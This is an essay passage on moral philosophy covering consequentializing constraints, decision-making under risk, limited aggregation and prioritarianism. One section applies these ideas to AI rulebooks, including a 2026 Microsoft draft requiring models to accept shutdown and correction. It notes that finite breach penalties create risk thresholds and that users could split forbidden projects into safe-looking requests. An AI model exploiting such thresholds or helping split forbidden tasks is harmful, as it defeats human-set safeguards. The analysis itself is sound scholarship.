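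The philosophers James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that someone who accepts this constraint need not give up on maximizing. They claim that for any plausible moral theory, one can construct a ranking of outcomes such that the theory permits exactly those acts whose outcomes rank highest. Philosophers call this construction "consequentializing". If it always works, the mathematics of maximization fits Kant's ethics or the Ten Commandments as well as it fits Bentham's ethics, and using it doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism.

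### From verdicts to a ranking

Writing a moral theory as maximization begins with a broad notion of an outcome. Utilitarians usually look only at what an act causes, but an outcome can include everything that would be true if the agent acted that way, including the act itself. The outcome of breaking a promise then includes the fact that someone has broken a promise. The next step is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls this the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. For example, on one possible theory, people must keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above outcomes in which she breaks one. Both theories forbid lying and murder, but the counterpart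 forbids them because their outcomes rank lower.

Ann's choice is harder to handle. She can bring about either of two worlds:

| | What Ann does | What Ben does |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Murders Cat | Murders nobody |
| World 2 | Murders nobody | Murders five strangers |

Counting murder as bad in itself doesn't help. World 1 contains one murder and World 2 contains five, so World 1 still ranks higher, which implies that Ann should kill Cat. Giving each murder more weight only widens the gap. Ranking World 2 higher would give the right verdict for Ann, but the wrong one for Ben if he faced a choice between the same two worlds, because the constraint requires him to choose World 1, in which he murders nobody. So no agent-neutral ranking, meaning one that is the same for everybody, can reproduce the constraint.

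Consequentializers therefore usually give each agent a separate, agent-relative ranking. Suppose an agent's own murders count −10 each in her ranking and other people's count −1. For Ann, World 1 scores −10 and World 2 scores −5, so she must not kill Cat. For Ben, World 1 scores −1 and World 2 scores −50, so he must not kill the strangers. These rankings give the right verdict for both of them.

With a weight of ten, Ann would still have to kill Cat if Ben were about to murder twenty people. To make the constraint absolute, her ranking must compare her own murders first and use everything else only to break ties. It may also have to count a murder she commits now for more than her later ones, since most people who accept the constraint think that she must not murder someone today even to prevent herself from murdering five people next year.

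Portmore and others think the agent can reasonably have such a ranking, though nobody would build it from a neutral point of view. The encyclopedia gives the example of Abe, who can keep his promise or break it to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A bystander has no good reason to care whose promises are broken, and so should prefer that fewer are. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, which gives him a reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his.

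### Rules written as utilities for a machine

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes the same kind of translation for computers. Hibbard starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A police robot that sees a hitman aiming at a victim may be unable to obey both halves of the law. Hibbard therefore gives each outcome a number. In his example, he assigns 0.8 to the victim being unhurt and the hitman dead, and 0.2 to the reverse. With his probabilities for hits, misses and wounds, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots.

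Those numbers depend on who gets shot and not on who does the shooting. To represent rules about the machine's own conduct, Hibbard attaches utilities to histories. A history h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) lists each action the machine has taken and the observation that followed. The value of a history is its own utility plus the discounted value of the best continuation:

v(h) = u(h) + γ × max v(ha),

where ha is the history h followed by action a, the maximum is over the available actions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value v(ha) is an average over the observations that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. Since the history contains the machine's actions, u can score it by the number and severity of the rules that the machine has broken. Hibbard concludes that utility functions can express rule-based ethics.

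This is consequentializing with an agent-relative ranking, because the function counts only the machine's own breaches. Hibbard calls the approach utilitarian only in the sense that the machine maximizes a utility function.

The scoring Hibbard suggests still doesn't produce constraints. A machine that minimizes the number of its breaches will break a rule once today if that is the only way to avoid breaking it five times later, unless it discounts the future heavily. Hibbard considers such comparisons an advantage, because the machine needs a way to choose when every available action breaks some rule. A designer who wanted a constraint could use a different function, such as one that penalizes earlier breaches far more than later ones. In either case, somebody has to know which verdicts the function should reproduce. Hibbard doubts that people can adequately describe their values in rules,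 and he would have machines learn those values statistically.

### Theories that resist

If the recipe worked for every theory whatever, consequentialism would be empty. To call an act right because it maximizes the good would mean only that it is right because it is right. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the recipe has limits. He defines consequentialism generously, as the claim that there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are those whose worlds rank highest. He then proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

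- Agent neutrality: which worlds it is right to choose from a given set does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: in every choice, at least one alternative is right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in some choice that includes both, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

Any theory with a single ranking clearly meets the conditions. To prove the other direction, we recover the ranking from the verdicts: y ranks at least as high as x whenever y is right in a choice between just those two. Because there are no dilemmas, at least one option in every pair is right, so the ranking is complete. If it were not transitive, there would be options x, y and z such that y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z does not rank at least as high as x. Then z is wrong in a choice between x and z, and by dominance it is also wrong when all three are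 available. If y were right in the three-way choice, dominance would make z wrong against y alone, but z is right there, so y must be wrong in the three-way choice. By the same reasoning, x must be wrong too, because y is right against x alone. Nothing would then be right in the three-way choice, which is a dilemma, so the ranking must be transitive.

The constraint against murder breaks agent neutrality, as Ann and Ben showed. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can break the second condition. If it is always wrong to violate a right, and every option open to an agent violates somebody's right, then whatever she does is wrong.

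Brown's example of a theory that breaks dominance is a form of satisficing, the view that an agent may choose something that is good enough. In his version, an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that any alternative would produce. Consider two choices, each among three worlds:

| World | Well-being | In the first choice | In the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | Right | Right |
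| w₂ | 80 | Wrong | Right |
| w₃ | 120 | Right | Not available |
| w₄ | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

In the first choice the cut-off is 80% of 120, which is 96, so w₁ is right and w₂ is wrong. In the second the cut-off is 80% of 100, which is 80, so w₁ and w₂ are both right. No single ranking can account for both choices, because the first requires w₁ to rank above w₂ and the second requires them to rank equally.

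Consequentializers have an answer to each case, but each answer has a drawback. For constraints, the obvious answer is to allow agent-relative rankings. Brown considers combining these into one large ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and a person, with Ann choosing the best of the pairs that contain her. But what anyone ought to do never depends on how Ann's pairs compare with Ben's, so many different large rankings fit the same verdicts, and none of them deserves to be called *the* good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem similarly doesn't determine how one person's utility scale compares with another's. Brown concludes that theories with agent-relative rankings give each person something different to maximize. This is a serious objection if consequentialism means that everyone should promote the same good, but it matters much less to decision theory, which has always allowed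 agents to have different preferences.

The other two conditions apply even to a single agent, since anyone who acts on one complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options satisfies both. Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas are implausible anyway, and Brown agrees. The philosopher Martin Peterson would accommodate dilemmas with a cyclic ranking, in which A is above B, B above C and C above A. Every option then has a better alternative and is therefore wrong, but the ranking is not transitive. To accommodate satisficing, one might describe the outcomes more fully, so that "80 when 120 was possible" and "80 when at most 100 was possible" count as different. As with the redescribed kidney lottery, the ranking then fits the verdicts only because the description of an outcome changes whenever the verdict does.

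### The same verdicts for different reasons

Dreier and Portmore disagree about what it would achieve if a theory with constraints could be translated into maximization. Portmore thinks the translated theory is better than the original. He wants to keep the idea he finds attractive in utilitarianism, that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer, without utilitarianism's unwelcome verdicts. Dreier thinks the two are the same theory in different notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The philosopher Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that these positions are incompatible, because if the two theories are the same, neither can be more attractive than the other.

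Schroeder himself objects that moral theories also explain their verdicts. A utilitarian and a Kantian might agree about every act and still disagree about why some acts are wrong. According to a Kantian, Ann must not kill Cat because Cat is owed respect. In the translated theory, the killing is wrong because it leads to a world that ranks low for Ann.

The difference can matter in practice, because two theories can agree on every case as a result of a further belief and disagree if that belief changes. The encyclopedia imagines a believer who thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills the greatest happiness. She agrees with the utilitarian about every act. But if she became convinced that God willed the torture of children, she would have to conclude that torturing them was right, while the utilitarian's view would not change.

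The philosopher Christopher Howard makes a related complaint about cases like Ann's, that the translation replaces concern for the victim with a self-indulgent wish to keep one's own hands clean. The encyclopedia replies that both explanations can be true. Cat's status as a person may be why Ann ought to prefer not to kill her, and this preference may be what makes the killing wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it assumes that what an agent ought to do depends on what she ought to prefer. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt, who defended moral duties against utilitarians in the first half of the twentieth century, held the opposite view, that broken promises are bad because it is wrong to break a promise. Each side finds its own order of explanation more natural, and comparing their verdicts can't settle the dispute because the verdicts are assumed to be the same.

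Dreier also suggests that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of an outcome worth choosing. Schroeder answers with a simple theory that Robert Nozick described: maximize the happiness of all living beings, but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Amounts of happiness can be traded off against each other, whereas an act either violates the prohibition or does not. Someone who holds this theory would naturally count only happiness as goodness, and say that some acts are wrong although their results are better. Schroeder's examples include a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. A single ranking puts such an act just below the least good permissible one, close to giving slightly too little to charity, and so hides the difference between the two kinds of wrong.

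He takes a practical example from health economics, where analysts can build a concern for fair distribution into cost-effectiveness analysis, but the simplest version just adds up the benefits. In a 1996 article on disability-adjusted life years, a measure of the health that people lose to illness and early death, Christopher Murray cited much evidence that people care how health is distributed. He still left distribution out, because the evidence conflicted and the basis for such concerns was contested. The framework could have included it, but leaving it out was the default. The example is a warning about modelling habits and does not show that the translation is impossible.

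### When the agent is unsure

A moral theory's verdicts about cases where the outcomes are certain don't tell an agent how to act under risk. Translating the theory into maximization could be most useful here. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes theories with constraints for this purpose, representing their verdicts as a ranking of outcomes and then applying decision theory to work out what they imply when the agent is unsure. A ranking is enough for choices under certainty, but expected utility theory also requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. This requirement causes problems when a constraint is absolute.

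Let A be the outcome in which Ann kills an innocent person, B an ordinary day, and C an ordinary day on which she also hears a good concert. She prefers C to B and B to A. Continuity requires some probability p above 0 at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If no benefit can justify any chance of killing an innocent person, there is no such p, because she prefers B to every such gamble. Her preferences then violate continuity, so no ordinary utility function represents them.

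Setting the utility of killing at minus infinity doesn't solve the problem, because a one-in-a-billion chance of killing would then have the same expected utility as certain killing. Almost anything Ann might do, including driving to the concert, carries some such chance, so almost everything would be forbidden. The opposite rule, which forbids only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person, would hardly ever forbid anything.

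A threshold seems a sensible compromise, with the constraint applying only when the act is likely enough to violate it. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, tested this idea with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose it is right to kill a murderous attacker but absolutely wrong to kill someone who is a danger only by accident, and you do not know which he is.

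Suppose you may shoot the skier if you are at least 95% sure that he is guilty. A second skier, on another slope, threatens ten other people. Each skier is guilty with probability 0.96, independently of the other, so each shooting is permitted on its own. But the probability that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so shooting both, taken as one act, is forbidden. Raising the threshold would not help, because under any threshold below certainty, two risks can be acceptable separately but unacceptable together.

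Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) that this way of adding up the risks misunderstands constraints. Constraints protect individuals, so you should consider separately how likely each skier is to be innocent. Each is unlikely enough to be innocent that you may shoot him, so you may shoot both, whether with two bullets or one. This removes the contradiction and fits the reason many people give for having constraints. But it would also permit you to shoot a hundred such attackers, even though you should expect to kill about four innocent people.

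In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney begins with a different weakness of thresholds: any particular number looks arbitrary. He derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option is hard to defend whatever one's attitude to risk.

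In Tarsney's example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. You would enjoy the game more, but keeping a promise matters more than any enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If the probability that you promised is exactly one half, the chances are:

| Chance of a result at least as good as | If you paint | If you go to the game |
|---|---|---|
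| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting when you had not promised | 1 | 0.5 |
| Watching the game when you had not promised | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is never behind and is sometimes ahead, so you ought to paint. If the probability of a promise drops to 0.49, the third row becomes 0.49 for painting and 0.51 for the game, and painting no longer dominates. The threshold of one half follows from the order of the results alone, without multiplying anything by infinity. But one half is far too lax for serious matters, since a judge should not feel free to sentence someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats dominance as a minimum, which a believer in constraints may supplement with stricter rules.

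The two skiers remain a problem at this threshold, since two attackers who are each guilty with probability 0.6 are both guilty with probability only 0.36. Tarsney's solution is to apply the test only to single choices, and to count a combination of choices as permissible if each choice in it is. If you can shoot the skiers separately but could also hit both with one bullet, he thinks you are still making two choices. But if you can only hit both with one bullet or hit neither, you are making a single choice, and shooting fails the test. So you may shoot both only if you could also have shot just one of them, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

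He thinks any absolutist must accept something comparably odd, and argues for this in small steps. It seems permissible to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people. If so, it seems permissible for a thousand people each to take such a risk, or for one person to take it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a single button. The button is almost certain to kill someone innocent, and on average it kills ten innocent people. Next, suppose it is certain to kill exactly ten, though nobody knows which ten. Finally, suppose their names are known. Pressing the button now means knowingly killing ten identified innocent people to save ten thousand, which an absolute constraint forbids. Tarsney would reject the step from separate choices to a single one. Under the person-by-person threshold of Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, the series stops only at the last step, so whether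 pressing the button is permissible depends on whether the killer knows the victims' names.

Others have tried to rescue absolute rules by ignoring very small risks, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that which risks are ignored then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A risk large enough to count may be divided into several that are each small enough to ignore.

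Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, generalizes the difficulty. He proves that any absolutist rule that judges a risky act without comparing it with the alternatives must either give no guidance about some risks or treat the same acts differently depending on whether they are described one by one or together. He identifies two rules that avoid this problem. The first is lexicographic, meaning that the agent maximizes the expected value of acting rightly and considers other benefits only to break ties. This rule is consistent but extremely strict, because the slightest improvement in the chance of acting rightly outweighs any amount of other good.

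The second rule puts an upper limit on the value of lesser goods. Lee-Stronach and Lazar use this approach in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) to defend absolute priorities with ordinary expected utility theory. To see how it works, let killing an innocent person have a value of −1, and let curing n headaches have a value of

0.01 × n/(n + 1000).

A thousand cures are worth 0.005, a million are worth almost 0.01, and no number is worth more than 0.01. So no number of cured headaches can justify killing someone, or even a 1% risk of it. But a 0.4% risk has an expected loss of 0.004, and a thousand cures are enough to justify it. Every value is finite, so continuity holds and the paralysis disappears.

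The drawback appears when the agent acts again. The second thousand cures add only about 0.0017, so the same 0.4% risk is no longer worth taking for them. This keeps the verdict on a series of acts consistent with the verdicts on each act, but it means that a headache matters less because other people have already had theirs cured. Lee-Stronach defends this by arguing that in many non-consequentialist theories the value of doing good depends on what else the act involves, so benefits achieved through a serious wrong may count for little. That explains why wrongdoing should reduce the value of a benefit, but it gives less reason why the number of other beneficiaries should reduce it. Tarsney worries more generally that assigning finite values to constraints and maximizing expected value gives up most of what made constraints distinctive.

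### Strict priorities in a machine's rulebook

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the AI models it builds itself. The code takes priority over the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model), which take priority over the user's instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Neither operators nor users can override the Absolute Constraints, which cover matters such as biological weapons and child sexual abuse material, or the Human Control Requirements, under which a model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. For other requests, the model is supposed to weigh the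 likelihood and severity of possible harm against the downside of refusing unnecessarily. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft, and planned to revise it by the end of the year and use it from 2027, as ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports.

The order resembles Lee-Stronach's lexicographic rule, with ordinary weighing of benefits and drawbacks at the lower level. It also raises the same question about risk. The draft forbids help with offensive cyberoperations but allows authorized defensive work, including writing and testing code that exploits a security flaw. The same code can serve both purposes, and a model can only estimate which one a user intends. Whoever trains the model has to decide how likely misuse must be before the prohibition applies.

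If the developer turns the rules into scores for training, that decision may be implicit in the numbers. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a breach subtracts 100 points from whatever the task earns. A system that maximizes its expected score will go ahead with the task whenever the chance of a breach is below 1%. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

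A threshold also gives users a reason to split a forbidden project into requests that each look safe enough, just as each of the two shots looks acceptable on its own. Hibbard recalls that Asimov used this weakness in his novel *The Naked Sun*, in which a criminal can split a crime into tasks for several robots, none of which knows it is taking part.

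## The view that benefits to different people cannot simply be added

Someone who believes in moral constraints can agree with utilitarians about which outcomes are best and disagree only about what people may do to bring them about. Other critics reject the utilitarian ranking of outcomes, because they deny that small benefits to enough people always make up for a grave loss to one person, even when providing them breaks no moral constraint.

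### One life and many lives

An hour of pain in the dentist's chair is worth bearing if it prevents weeks of toothache, because the patient who bears the pain also gets the relief. Utilitarians reason about a whole society in the same way, and accept a loss to Ann for a larger gain to Ben. Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He thought utilitarians add up different people's benefits and losses by imagining an impartial spectator who feels everyone's pleasures and pains as his own and weighs them as a sensible person weighs the parts of a single life. Scanlon (2025) restates the objection in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, arguing that utilitarians replace impartial concern for different individuals with concern for a quantity of happiness, whoever has it.

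Nozick used the dentist example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that when Ben gains from Ann's loss, no larger being exists that bears the loss and receives the gain. He wrote, "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." Nozick took this as an argument for constraints, while Rawls took it as an argument against judging institutions by the total benefit they produce.

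The objection applies fairly well to Harsanyi's impartial observer, who treats many people's lives as possible outcomes for one chooser. It applies less easily to his aggregation theorem, because nobody in that argument imagines being anyone else, and the sum still follows from ex ante Pareto and the axioms. A critic who stresses that people are separate has to say which of those premises is false, and what to do when someone will lose out whatever happens.

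### Five lives against one

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. Six strangers will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between David and the five, whereas most people think he should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one.

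If the drug belonged to David and the five told him that their deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the five stands to lose more than he does. Their five losses, Taurek says, do not add up to a loss that anyone suffers. Taurek would add up objects, so if a fire threatened six equally valuable things, he would rescue the five in one room and leave the one in the other. But he cares about people's losses because of what they mean to those who suffer them. He would toss a coin to decide whom to save, which gives each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

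Taurek's argument depends on a step from what David may do to what anyone else may do. He holds that if David may keep the drug, a third party may take David's point of view and give it to him. Taurek accepts that the same reasoning covers unequal losses, so that if Ben may save his own arm instead of Cat's life, a bystander may also save Ben's arm and let Cat die. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) identified the premise that we ought to do whatever the owner of the arm ought to do, and asked whether any difference between him and us could make it false. An obvious difference is that he would lose his own arm, while a bystander would lose nothing. It may be permissible for people to favour themselves to avoid such a loss without being permissible for everybody else to favour them too.

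Flipping a coin also looks worse if the six know that one of them will need the whole supply, but not which one. A rule of saving the five then gives each of them a 5/6 chance of living, while a coin gives each of them 1/2, so the rule is better by ex ante Pareto. Taurek can answer that in his case David already knows he is the one who needs the whole supply, and that a bargain David would have accepted in ignorance gives him no reason to accept death now. Harsanyi's argument depends on the opposite view, that the judgment made in ignorance is the moral one.

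### Headaches and a death

Saving five lives instead of one is the easy case for summation. The hard case comes from small harms. Suppose that dying now would cost someone 40 good years, which is 350,400 hours. Suppose also that a mild headache lasts an hour and makes that hour a tenth worse, a loss of 0.1 good hours. Then

350,400 ÷ 0.1 = 3,504,000,

so 3,504,000 headaches are exactly as bad as the death, and one more makes them worse. A utilitarian who could prevent either would have to let the person die. Different estimates change only the number. If a death costs D and a headache costs h, any number of headaches above D/h outweighs the death, and such a number exists so long as D is finite and h is above zero.

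Scanlon invented a well-known case of this kind for *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. If enough people are watching, simply adding up the benefits and harms favours waiting, but Scanlon thought it obvious that the rescuers should not wait. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the passage during that year's tournament and doubted, perhaps in jest, that most people would agree.

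Scanlon's explanation came from contractualism, his moral theory that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In 1998 he compared objections one person at a time. Jones's objection to an hour of agony is far stronger than any single viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football, so the number of viewers doesn't matter.

Comparing people one at a time gives bad results in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism recounts an example of Parfit's in which Blue and a million others will all die at 30. Doctors can either let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. No other person's gain of five years matches the 35 years Blue would lose, so this method implies that the doctors should give her 40 more years and the others none. Parfit called this clearly false.

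Scanlon now agrees that he was wrong to rule out all adding across people. In his revised account, each objector must consider everybody's reasons, which lets numbers count without treating anyone's loss as bigger than it is. Suppose a lifeguard can reach four swimmers (W, X, Y and Z) or three (A, B and C), and W objects to a principle that would let the lifeguard save the three. A, B and C would drown if W's objection succeeded, so their reasons count against it. But X, Y and Z would live, and their reasons balance those of A, B and C. Nothing is left to oppose W's own reason, so W can reasonably reject the principle, as can X, Y and Z.

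This works because all seven stand to lose the same thing. When the losses are unequal, Scanlon needs to know how many smaller losses balance a larger one, and he knows of no satisfactory general account. In the transmitter room case, he now asks whether the viewers' enjoyment is relevant to the decision. The company owes its viewers an uninterrupted match, so the number of viewers matters when it schedules routine maintenance. But Jones's agony cancels that obligation, so there is no enjoyment to add up. Scanlon grants that this judgment of relevance is itself broadly moral. That weakens the theory's claim to explain the verdict, because most of the verdict is already contained in the judgment that the viewers' enjoyment does not count.

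### Letting only comparable claims compete

Many philosophers favor limited aggregation, the view that benefits to different people should be added in some cases but not in others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common convictions: that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden instead of saving one from death, and that we should save one person from death instead of sparing any number of people a very minor harm. In Voorhoeve's version, a person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. One then adds up the strengths of the claims that count and satisfies the set with the greatest total.

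Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes that we should count a person's claim if we could sympathize with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. For example, we can sympathize with someone who wants to avoid a lifetime in bed even though a stranger will die as a result, but hardly with someone who wants to avoid a headache in the same circumstances.

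This view can lead to choices that form a cycle, like the preferences in a money pump, when there are three kinds of harm. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) gives an example. Suppose that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and that mild impairments do not count against a death. Then we should prevent ten severe impairments instead of one death, and a hundred mild ones instead of the ten severe ones, but one death instead of the hundred mild ones. Defenders reply that what one ought to choose can depend on what else is available, because ignoring a dying person to prevent mild impairments shows her disrespect. Tomlin finds this reply convincing, but his own objections need only two groups.

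He imagines a lifeboat crew heading for a hundred people who face mild impairment, instead of ten others who face severe impairment. The crew then learn that the larger group also includes someone who is dying. If a claim counts only when it is comparable to the strongest claim in the whole situation, the hundred mild claims stop counting. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, so the crew would have to turn round, which means that adding a dying person to the larger group has made it less worth saving.

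A defender could instead compare each claim only with those on the other side. Suppose one group is a single dying person and the other is ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten narrowly win. Now add one person facing mild impairment to the first group and a billion such people to the second. The claim added to the first group counts because the most serious harm on the other side is severe impairment, but the billion claims don't count because they compete with a death. That one claim can tip the balance, and we should then abandon the ten and the billion to save two people. Mann's *The relevance view* defends and extends limited aggregation in reply to Tomlin, but defenders of limited aggregation have to say much more about which claims should be compared with which.

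*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) offers a rule for when smaller claims can together balance a larger one, while answering a challenge from the philosopher Joe Horton. It ranks four harms: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Two claims at one level balance one claim at the level above, and claims compete only if they are at most two levels apart. So four lost limbs balance a death, four lost fingers balance a case of paraplegia, and lost fingers never count against a death.

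| Choice | Better choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A: one death, or B: five lost limbs | B | Four limbs balance a death |
| C: 100 cases of paraplegia, or D: 1,000 lost fingers | D | 400 fingers balance the paraplegia |
| A: one death, or D: 1,000 lost fingers | A | Fingers don't count against a death |
| C: 100 cases of paraplegia, or B: five lost limbs | C | Paraplegia is worse and more people face it |

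Now suppose the hospital merges A with C and B with D, and can treat only one of the merged wards. The first two rows suggest treating B and D, and the last two suggest treating A and C. Whichever ward limited aggregationists choose, they must accept that two options can each win separately but lose when combined. Hart accepts this. Similarly, a football team with the better player in every position may still lose. His rule is to match each claim with the closest one on the other side. By this rule, the paraplegia cancels the lost limbs. The death remains, and the fingers don't count against it, so the hospital should treat A and C.

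Hart's rule also avoids Horton's other result, in which a winning group loses after gaining more and stronger claims than its rival gains. But who gets treated still depends on how administrators bundle the wards. If they can fund the wards in each of the first two rows independently, they should treat the limbs and the fingers. If they can fund only A and C together or B and D together, they should leave both groups untreated. Hart can explain why the bundling matters, but the explanation may not satisfy a patient in ward B.

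Risk makes it even harder to deny that headaches can outweigh a death. Suppose ten million people have the headache described above, and a pill would cure it but has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing the person who takes it. For each person, the expected loss from the risk is 350,400 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 0.035 good hours, and the gain is 0.1. Each has a better prospect with the pill, so by ex ante Pareto everyone should get it. On average, one person will die and just under ten million headaches will be cured. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, used risk to argue that no limited form of aggregation can be adequate. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that similar arguments work without risk. He thinks they rest on principles about series of choices over time, and that these principles are doubtful for other reasons. Even if Wu is right, ex ante Pareto alone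 favours the pill, so anyone who objects to the pill has to reject that principle. Someone who accepts the pill but would still rescue Jones has to explain why it matters so much that Jones is already the one in pain.

### Giving more weight to the worse off

Parfit had a different explanation of why we sometimes side with one person against many. He thought one person can have a special claim because she is much worse off than the others. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and each of many others faces 10, and we can spare either Blue or the others all their pain. Adding up the days favours the others once there are more than ten of them, but most people would help Blue, as would comparing people one at a time. Now suppose everyone faces 100 days, so Blue is no worse off than the others, and we can spare Blue all 100 or spare everybody, including Blue, 10 days each. Comparing people one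 at a time still favours Blue, because she has the most at stake, but Parfit thinks that is plainly wrong.

Prioritarians build this thought into the sum. They rank outcomes by

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where w₁ to wₙ are the well-being levels of n people and g is an increasing, concave function. "Concave" means that each further unit of well-being adds less to V than the one before. The square root is a convenient example.

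| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Plain sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25 | 25 | 50 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Uneven | 49 | 1 | 50 | 7 + 1 = 8 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between the two outcomes, while a prioritarian prefers the even one. They differ because prioritarians hold that well-being itself matters less when it goes to someone who already has plenty. Bernoulli's point, which a utilitarian can accept, is only about money. Prioritarians don't value equality for its own sake, so they would not favor reducing Ann from 49 to 1, which would make her equal to Ben but lower V from 8 to 2.

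Under prioritarianism, enough small benefits can still outweigh a large one. With square roots, raising one person from 1 to 49 adds 6 to V, while raising someone from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05. It therefore takes 121 of these small gains to outweigh the large one, compared with 49 under the plain sum. Prioritarians who want to rescue Jones however many people are watching need a further principle.

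They also conflict with ex ante Pareto. Suppose a coin toss will leave Ann at 49 and Ben at 1, or the reverse, and the alternative is a certain 24 for both. If a gamble's value to a person is its expected value in these numbers, the toss is worth 25 to each, so it is better for both. But either result is uneven and has a V of 8, while two people at 24 give a V of about 9.8. A prioritarian who ranks gambles by the expected value of V therefore rejects a gamble that is better for everyone. The same conflict arises when the choice affects only Ann. Her toss between 49 and 1 has an expected V of 4, the same as a certain 16, so the prioritarian would prefer that she get a certain 17, even though the gamble is worth 25 to her.

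Many people find that last result hard to accept, since the only person affected would be better off gambling. The two-person case is easier to defend. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto, and cites *Decide as you would with full information!* by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. That advice applies to the coin toss. Someone who knew the coin would land heads would prefer two people at 24 to one at 49 and one at 1, and the same is true for tails. It seems odd to prefer the toss only because one doesn't yet know which person it will harm.

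Another version of prioritarianism applies the function to each person's expected well-being. The toss then scores √25 + √25 = 10 and beats the certain 24s, in line with ex ante Pareto. But however the coin lands, the result scores only 8, the same as choosing the uneven outcome without a toss. This version therefore violates independence, as did the preference for tossing a coin for the kidney in Diamond's example. By Harsanyi's theorem, prioritarians who use the same numbers for well-being and for gambles must give up either ex ante Pareto or one of the axioms.

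### Populations of different sizes

In the cases so far, the same people exist whatever happens. But many policies affect how many people will ever live, and such a policy can raise total well-being while lowering the average, or the reverse. In the table, zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Population | Who is in it | Total (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
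| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and another 10 billion at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 billion at 75 | 1,500 | 75 |
| Z | 2,000 billion at 1 | 2,000 | 1 |

The total ranks Z first, followed by B, A+ and A. The average ranks A first, followed by B, A+ and Z.

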